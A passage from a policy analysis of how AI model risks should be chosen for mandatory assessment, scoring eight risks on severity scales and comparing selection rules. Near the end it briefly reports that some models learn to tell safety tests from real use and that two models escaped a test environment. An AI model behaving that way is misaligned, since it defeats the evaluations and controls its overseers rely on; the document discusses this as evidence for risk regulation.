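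Companies can also weaken their voluntary commitments. Google's AI principles used to rule out certain technologies that violate human rights, including some uses in weapons and surveillance. The company replaced this with a promise of due diligence to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*). A regulator that relied on companies' own lists would have to expect changes like this.

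### What happened when the law required rights categories

The EU's Digital Services Act shows what companies do when they have no choice of categories. Under Article 34, very large online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and again before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must always consider four groups of risk:

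- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Platforms must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. A recital suggests they consider whether a harm could affect many people, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. These criteria are close to scope and irremediability in the Guiding Principles. Article 34 also requires platforms to examine how their recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees), advertising and use of data influence these risks. It is therefore, in principle, a good model for a mandatory rights category.

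Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first risk assessment reports and audits under the rule in late 2024, according to Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The institute found that most of the reports did not sufficiently address the role of platform design and were vague about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. Kroet reported in March 2025 that a coalition of civil society groups had similarly found that many platforms concentrated on moderating content and did not ask whether their own design might be "a root cause of harm".

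Meta's report on Facebook, for example, says that risks can arise when users share content or behave in ways that break Facebook's rules. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* found that the report mostly mentions design only where it might worsen a problem caused by users or outside attackers. As a result, the report barely covers some well-known risks, such as excessive use. An assessment organised around rule-breaking is likely to miss the harm to a teenager who stays up until three in the morning watching videos that the rules allow.

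Liberties and EPD, two European organisations that work on civil liberties and democracy, also found Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram nearly identical, although the two services differ in their users and content. When they later compared the first and second rounds of reports, they found that platforms still blamed systemic risks mainly on "bad actors", such as foreign governments spreading disinformation. The platforms gave much less attention to ranking posts by engagement or to the money people can make from popular content.

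The pattern has exceptions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted in its feedback on the reports that Google's explicitly discusses how YouTube's features and design may influence users' behaviour, in connection with addictive use. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, whose findings appear in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, saw some progress in the most recent reports, but still found vague descriptions of risk and too little attention to fundamental rights, even in reports of more than 100 pages.

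Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter regulation of platforms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. A Lawfare article instead criticized observers for largely ignoring the substance of the reports. It argues that someone first has to define concretely what a good assessment contains. Otherwise, even companies that try to comply cannot know whether they have, and regulators may enforce the law selectively.

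Regulators cooperate through the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national authorities and the Commission. Its first report on systemic risks also has a gap, because it covered only risks that had already materialised. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) objects that readers cannot tell which sources support which of the Board's claims, and that the report leaves out foreseeable harm, which the law also covers. Critics of the AI Code made the opposite complaint, that its drafters had preferred speculative dangers to documented ones.

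The platforms' experience suggests how a similar rule for AI models could go wrong. If the Code required every provider to assess "discrimination", a provider could write at length about users who ask for racist jokes, report how many of these requests its model refuses, and never test how the model ranks job applications. To prevent this, the rule would have to name the behaviour the provider must test, such as treating equally qualified men and women differently, and require the provider to publish its method. Even a poorly applied category has some value. Critics could point to what Facebook's report left out because the law had required Meta to publish it. When a provider decides under the Code that it need not assess discrimination, the public usually has nothing comparable to read.

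### Whether companies follow severity or something else

There is little research on how companies set human rights priorities. In a study of oil and gas companies, Olsen et al. note that there is little empirical work on how firms manage their human rights obligations, and that even less is known about whether their policies reduce the worst abuses, such as murder and torture. Obara's *What Does This Mean?* closely examines how 22 British companies understand and talk about human rights, but not how they choose between risks. Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations*, studied how stock markets react when a company's involvement in violations becomes public. Those reactions can show whether a company has a financial reason to fear bad publicity, but not whether that fear determines its priorities.

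None of these studies compares companies' chosen risks with an independent rating of severity. The comparison is difficult because different motives often lead to the same choice. Almost any company would put child sexual abuse material near the top of its list, and any of several reasons could explain why: the harm is extremely grave, a scandal would be ruinous, the law is strict, and companies have established tools for detecting known images.

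A better test would use risks for which the explanations make different predictions. Copyright claims can cost an AI developer a lot of money, though the harm to each author is usually less severe than the harm from a physical attack. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a language with few speakers, the harm may be severe, but it is hard to measure and unlikely to get news coverage in California. Researchers could ask independent panels, including people from the affected groups, to rate the severity of 50 such risks. They could then check which ones companies test in depth, and whether the severity ratings predict this better than news coverage, lawsuits or the existence of a ready-made test.

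Until someone does this, the best evidence is what companies say and do, which suggests that severity matters but is rarely the only factor. OpenAI set its threshold at thousands of deaths, and Google excluded the riskiest kinds of footage from its celebrity tool. But OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable. Platforms may concentrate on users who break the rules partly because violations are easier to measure, and partly because blaming users is more comfortable than blaming the product. Platforms already count the posts they remove, while it is much harder to estimate how a recommender system affects a teenager's mental health.

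Companies have legitimate reasons to consider more than severity, such as whether a test would reveal anything useful. BSR reports that model developers are several steps away from the people who use their models and may lack expertise in medicine, law or welfare. It also reports that intense competition and concerns about commercial confidentiality hinder cooperation on safety.

Limited leverage, meaning little power to change what others do, is a weaker excuse for leaving a risk unassessed, because it affects only how the company can respond to a harm. The summary of Meta's India assessment, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Platforms In India Found Exposed To Human Rights Risks*, describes the salient risks, including incitement to violence, as "caused by third parties". That may be accurate, but Meta still decides which posts its software recommends to those third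 parties' audiences.

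## Eight model risks scored by severity

Companies rarely publish the ratings behind their choice of risks, but BSR has published the scale it normally starts from. Applying a similar scale to a mixed list of model risks shows which ones would have to be assessed under the UN criteria. The result depends as much on how the ratings are combined as on the ratings themselves.

### BSR's five-point scale

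BSR rates each harm on four criteria, with five levels for each, because many companies already use five-point scales in their ordinary risk management. If 5 is always the worst level, the scale looks roughly like this:

| Level | Scope: share of the relevant population | Scale: effect on well-being | Can a remedy restore people? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest | Minimal or indirect | Yes | 0–10% |
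| 2 | Limited | Moderate or indirect | Probably | 10–40% |
| 3 | A majority | Serious or direct | Possibly | 40–70% |
| 4 | A larger majority | Lasting | Rarely | 70–90% |
| 5 | All or a very large part | Irreversible | No | 90–100%, or already happening |

The first three levels for scale describe how serious a harm is, but the fourth describes a lasting harm and the fifth an irreversible one. Irremediability therefore counts twice, once under its own heading and once under scale. If the levels are applied literally, a small permanent scar would score 5 for scale, while a week of wrongful detention with no lasting effects could not score more than 3.

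The lowest band for likelihood is also too wide. It gives a 0.1% risk the same score as a 9% risk, though the second is 90 times as likely. For the worst harms, most of the differences experts are trying to estimate fall within this band. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over five years, these figures come to about 1.5% and 7%, so the score stays at 1 even though the annual risk is five times as high.

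*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0% if it helped many more science graduates make pathogens and plan attacks. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, but the likelihood score would again stay at 1 because both probabilities fall in the same band.

The levels for scope suit a single product better than a general-purpose model. If the relevant population is the whole EU, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people affects about 0.02% of it and scores 1. BSR adapts its criteria to each assessment and may replace the population shares with numerical ranges, which would solve this problem. It also warns that numbers should not override professional judgement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) suggests that coarse scales can still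 help where severity is hard to measure. It notes that some proposals space the levels geometrically, so that each level represents several times as much harm as the one below.

### Testing models against the criteria

Ratings like these usually come from an assessor's judgement. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) tried to base them on tests of the models instead.

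Raman and colleagues studied headline writing in political journalism because newsrooms already use language models for headlines and many readers see only the headline. The test concerned Donald Trump's false claim, made in a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They collected coverage from 14 news organisations with different political leanings and asked five models to write headlines for the articles: Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. They worded the request in 12 ways, for example with and without an instruction to be "clear, unbiased".

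For the right of access to information, they sorted the headlines into those that called the claim false, those that discredited it indirectly, and those that did neither. They used the type of failure to measure scale and its frequency to measure likelihood. For scope, they counted the uncorrected headlines that referred to Haitians, immigrants or migrants. For freedom of thought, they checked whether a model had made the original headline more partisan or reversed its political slant.

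Overall, 53.3% of the headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% corrected it indirectly and 18.5% did not correct it. Claude did best, correcting the claim explicitly in 65.8% of its headlines and failing to correct it in 13.8%. Llama did worst, with 48.2% explicit corrections and 24.8% failures. Political distortion was much rarer. The models significantly amplified a headline's slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%.

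The results for scope are harder to interpret. When Claude failed to correct the claim, it named the ethnic group 72.8% of the time, the highest rate of the five, and Raman and colleagues conclude that this increases the scope of the risk. But Claude had few failures, so headlines that named the group without correcting the claim were only about 10% of its total. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 51.9%. If Llama's was at least that high, then at least 13% of all its headlines named the group without correcting the claim, and Claude would be the safer of the two on this measure as well. The measure also differs from scope in the UN sense because it counts headlines that mention a group, not people harmed, and a test of a model alone cannot show how many people will read its headlines.

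Raman and colleagues left remediability out of the metrics because it depends on who uses the model. An editor might correct a misleading headline before publication, whereas an automatic news feed would not. This is a good reason, although an editor who catches a mistake in time prevents the harm rather than remedying it. Remediability in the UN sense is whether misled readers, or Haitians endangered by the rumour, could return to their earlier position. The researchers considered remediability only when interpreting the results, and judged it to be limited, partly because people who see a headline on social media may never see the correction.

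A provider that assesses a model before knowing its uses has the same problem. It can measure how often and how badly the model fails, but it has to make an assumption about whether anyone could repair the damage. This is easy for harms such as death, which no product can reverse, but the remedy for an employer's unfair rejection depends on whether the employer keeps records and offers an appeal. The cautious assumption is that customers have no such safeguards. This will overstate the harm from careful customers, but the provider can correct the rating once it knows who they are.

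The study covers a single claim in English, and companies have since replaced the models it examined, so its method is now more useful than its figures. Raman and colleagues also advise against reducing the metrics to one score, because failures can be worse together than alone. A regulator with a fixed list can't fully follow that advice, since it must eventually decide whether to include each category.

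### The eight risks

The following scores are illustrative. They apply to one very popular general-purpose model over five years, and someone with better information could reasonably change many of them by a point. Each score describes a particular scenario, not a whole category.

Scope runs from fewer than 10,000 people (1) to more than 10 million (5), and each threshold is ten times the one before. Scale measures only the gravity of the harm, to avoid counting irremediability twice. It runs from a nuisance (1), through the loss of something a person depends on, such as a job (3), to death or a comparable loss (5). Irremediability and likelihood use BSR's levels. Scale and scope always describe the same people, since otherwise a few deaths and a million minor inconveniences could be scored as one enormous harm.

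Several scores draw on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. The survey ran over three rounds in which the experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Other scores draw on accounts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

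For a biological or chemical attack, the scenario is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, whose probability the biosecurity experts estimated. Their estimates give it a likelihood score of 1. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar results from top generalist forecasters, which makes it less likely that the low figure reflects only the biosecurity experts' point of view.

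Loss of control means that nobody can stop a model and it causes more than a million deaths. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, this risk persists while models get better at operating autonomously. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, at about 17% over five years, which gives a likelihood score of 2.

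In the scenario for a large-scale cyber-attack, several million people lose power or hospital care for some days. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) reports that AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. That shows skill, but not how likely such an attack is to succeed against a real power grid, so the likelihood score of 3 is a guess.

In the mass manipulation scenario, a covert campaign misleads more than 10 million voters. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, about 22% of experts named disinformation and influence among their three greatest concerns. The survey measures concern, not how many votes such campaigns change, so the likelihood score of 3 is another guess.

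Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, score 5 for likelihood because they are already a documented problem. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists non-consensual intimate images among the established harms from AI. The scope score assumes that between 100,000 and a million people appear in such images over five years.

The scenario for discrimination in decisions is that between one and ten million people unfairly lose a job, a loan or a home. Raman and colleagues cite research in which AI recruitment tools systematically preferred applicants by race and gender. They also cite translation errors that led officials to reject refugees' asylum applications.

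Exposure of personal data means the model reveals private facts about several hundred thousand people, most of whom suffer distress or a modest loss. Saeri and colleagues count privacy violations among the AI harms that people already experience daily. The worst cases are much graver. In BSR's example, a chatbot reveals someone's details, another person publishes them, and an attacker then uses them.

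The evidence is thinnest for suicide among users. One anonymous expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues wrote that toxic and unsafe content had already led to loss of life. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. Suicide scores 4 instead of 5 for likelihood because it is difficult to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death.

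| Risk | Scope | Scale | Irremediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Large-scale cyber-attack | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mass manipulation | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sexual images of children or non-consenting adults | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Discrimination in decisions | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Exposure of personal data | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
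| Suicide among users | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

### Three rules, three lists

A regulator could use these scores in several ways to decide which risks must be assessed. Under a top-level rule, a risk must be assessed if any one of its three severity factors scores 5. Under a sum rule, the three factors must add up to at least 12 out of 15. Under a product rule, the mean of the three factors multiplied by likelihood must be at least 12 out of 25, as with a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 3.

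| Risk | Top-level rule | Sum rule | Product rule | Specified risk in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Yes | Yes (13) | No (4.3) | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes (14) | No (9.3) | Yes |
| Large-scale cyber-attack | No | No (10) | No (10.0) | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | No (11) | No (11.0) | Yes |
| Sexual images of children or non-consenting adults | Yes | Yes (12) | Yes (20.0) | No |
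| Discrimination in decisions | No | No (10) | Yes (16.7) | No |
| Exposure of personal data | No | No (9) | Yes (15.0) | No |
| Suicide among users | Yes | No (11) | Yes (14.7) | No |

Only sexual images pass all three rules, yet they are not on the Code's fixed list. The harm to each victim is grave, nobody can remove every copy, and the harm is already happening. The Code leaves these images to the provider's screening because older models can make them too, which is not a factor in any of the three rules.

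The product rule selects exactly the four risks that the Code does not specify. This is partly an accident of the cut-off, since lowering it from 12 to 9 would make the rule select every risk except the biological attack. It also happens because likelihood scores tend to be higher for harms that have already occurred, and most of the Code's fixed list consists of disasters that have not.

The large-scale cyber-attack fails every rule, even though it is on every developer's list of risks. It fails because the scenario includes everyone who loses power or hospital care, and most of them recover. If the regulator counted only patients who die because their hospital's computers fail, scope would fall to 1, but scale and irremediability would rise to 5, and the attack would pass the top-level rule. The regulator should therefore score each group of victims separately and use the most severe result.

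Discrimination passes only the product rule, so its place on the list depends on its likelihood. But its scale score is open to dispute. The UN guide lists systematic discrimination among the gross abuses that companies must always prioritise. If the regulator thought that one biased model used by thousands of employers amounted to systematic discrimination, it could raise the scale score from 3 to 5. The sum would then be 12, and discrimination would pass all three rules.

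A narrower category, such as translation errors in asylum claims, would have a similar effect without that legal argument. Someone whose claim fails because of such an error could be deported and then tortured or killed. There may be few victims, but scale would be 5, which is enough for the top-level rule.

Some experts already place these harms beside the catastrophic ones. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman (a different Raman), Madkour and colleagues recommend thresholds for "intolerable" risks. Their list includes discrimination and toxic content, such as sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, as well as weapons, cyber-attacks and model autonomy. They had defined intolerable risks by capability in an earlier version, but widened the definition partly because of the Code's second draft, which still had discrimination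 on its main list.

### A grave harm to a few people

Suicide among users scores 5 for both scale and irremediability but only 1 for scope, so it falls one point short of the sum rule's threshold. Under that rule, assessment would become mandatory only if the number of deaths passed 10,000. Providers should arguably have to assess the risk before that many people die. The top-level rule avoids this delay because it needs only one factor to reach the top level.

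Oddly, the sum rule can also make a risk look less severe when the regulator counts more victims. If the regulator includes everyone whose mental health seriously worsens after they use the model, perhaps several hundred thousand people, scope rises to 3. But most of these people survive and many recover, so scale might fall to 4 and irremediability to 3, which would lower the total from 11 to 10.

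Scales designed for disasters give such harms even less weight. On the scale used by Saeri and colleagues, between 1 and 99 deaths count as "substantial", the third of five levels. This may help explain why "overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to harmful dependence on a chatbot, ranked only 20th of the 24 risks by severity. It ranked eighth when experts named their greatest concerns. But the two rankings came from different groups, because experts rated severity only in fields they knew, while all of them could choose from the full list of concerns. The difference might mean that the severity scale leaves something out, or only that people worry more about risks outside their own field.

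A provider can address some grave harms to small groups with little effort. For example, it could test how its model responds to users who mention suicide, in several languages and in both short and long conversations. A provider can't fully assess every conceivable harm to a few people, so the top-level rule still needs to require some evidence linking the harm to the model. The lawsuit and the expert's comment are weak evidence of how many people have died, but they are enough to justify a test.

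### A mild harm to millions

Mass manipulation passes the top-level rule only because it reaches more than 10 million people. Requiring a minimum score for scale (gravity) would keep trivial errors in popular models off the list, but it could remove manipulation too. If scope counted only when scale was at least 3, assessing manipulation would no longer be mandatory, because its scale score is 2.

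The score of 2 reflects the limited harm that a false story does to each voter it keeps at home. It doesn't account for the wider effect of keeping a million voters at home, which can change who governs the country and so affect people who never saw the story. BSR acknowledges that human rights focus mainly on individuals, so an assessment based on them may not fully capture effects on society as a whole.

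The regulator could instead count as victims all citizens whose right to take part in genuine elections loses much of its value. Scale might then be 4 and the sum 13. This treats the stolen election as the harm and the misled voters as its cause. This approach is reasonable only if the campaign could plausibly change the result. Otherwise, the regulator could score any political falsehood as a stolen election.

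*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that small harms can also accumulate into catastrophic ones. Exposure of personal data might be an example. One leaked fact is a modest harm, but a person who expects every private message to become public may stop seeing a doctor or talking to journalists. None of the three rules covers such accumulation unless the regulator writes a scenario for it.

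### An extreme harm of unknown probability

Loss of control has the highest sum in the table, 14, but it fails the product rule because its likelihood is only 2. That likelihood score is uncertain because the experts' 17% estimate assumes that companies and governments carry on as usual. If they take practical precautions, the estimate falls to about 9%, which is in BSR's lowest band, and the product drops from 9.3 to 4.7.

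The estimate may also be too high. It covers outcomes other than a million deaths, such as very large financial losses. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though a catastrophe there meant at least 800 million deaths. There is no historical record to check these estimates against.

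Testing may not settle it either. Fattahi reports that some models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a model can escape its test environment, but not how often such an escape would end in mass death.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty, for example by comparing the upper end of an estimate with the threshold. They also warn that an assessor who relies only on probabilities may focus on the dangers that have meaningful estimates. A simpler solution is to ignore likelihood when a harm is extreme and there is a plausible way for the model to cause it. This follows the UN rule that low likelihood alone can't justify giving a severe harm less priority. It also makes sense when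 deciding what to assess, because an assessment is one of the few ways to find out how likely the harm is.

Another weakness of the product rule is that it multiplies levels rather than amounts, so the result is not the expected harm. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people has a mean severity of 4.3, only 1.4 times that of the personal data leak. An event that is certain to happen has five times the likelihood score of one with a 1% chance, although it is 100 times as likely.

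Estimates of actual deaths lead to a different ranking. An epidemic that would kill 100,000 people and has a 1.5% chance of happening each year amounts to 1,500 expected deaths a year. Suicide among users, at fewer than 10,000 deaths in five years, amounts to fewer than 2,000 a year. The two risks could be about equal, but the product rule gives suicide more than three times the score. Anyone weighing severity against probability should use actual estimates where they exist instead of multiplying scores from 1 to 5.

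### Moving one disputed score

The likelihood of a biological attack is probably the score that experts have studied most. Changing it has no effect under the top-level or sum rule, which do not use likelihood. Under the product rule, it has surprisingly little:

| Estimate | Chance over five years | Likelihood score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity experts' baseline, 0.3% a year | 1.5% | 1 | 4.3 |
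| The same experts, if models gain certain capabilities, 1.5% a year | 7% | 1 | 4.3 |
| Twice that, 3% a year | 14% | 2 | 8.7 |
| AI risk experts, for any catastrophe from weapons or cyber-attacks | 21% | 2 | 8.7 |
| Lowest chance that would pass the cut-off of 12 | Just over 40% | 3 | 13.0 |

The doubled estimate has a basis in forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial in which the organisation Active Site tested how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. But they also thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful.

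The estimates in the table range from 1.5% to 21%, a fourteenfold difference, but none is high enough to make assessing the biological attack mandatory. For that, the regulator would have to believe that such an epidemic was at least 40% likely within five years. If the cut-off were lowered from 12 to 8, assessing the attack would be mandatory at an estimate of 14% or 21%, but not at 1.5% or 7%. However, the other seven risks would all be mandatory at that cut-off, so the biological attack would be the only one of the eight that a provider might not have to assess.
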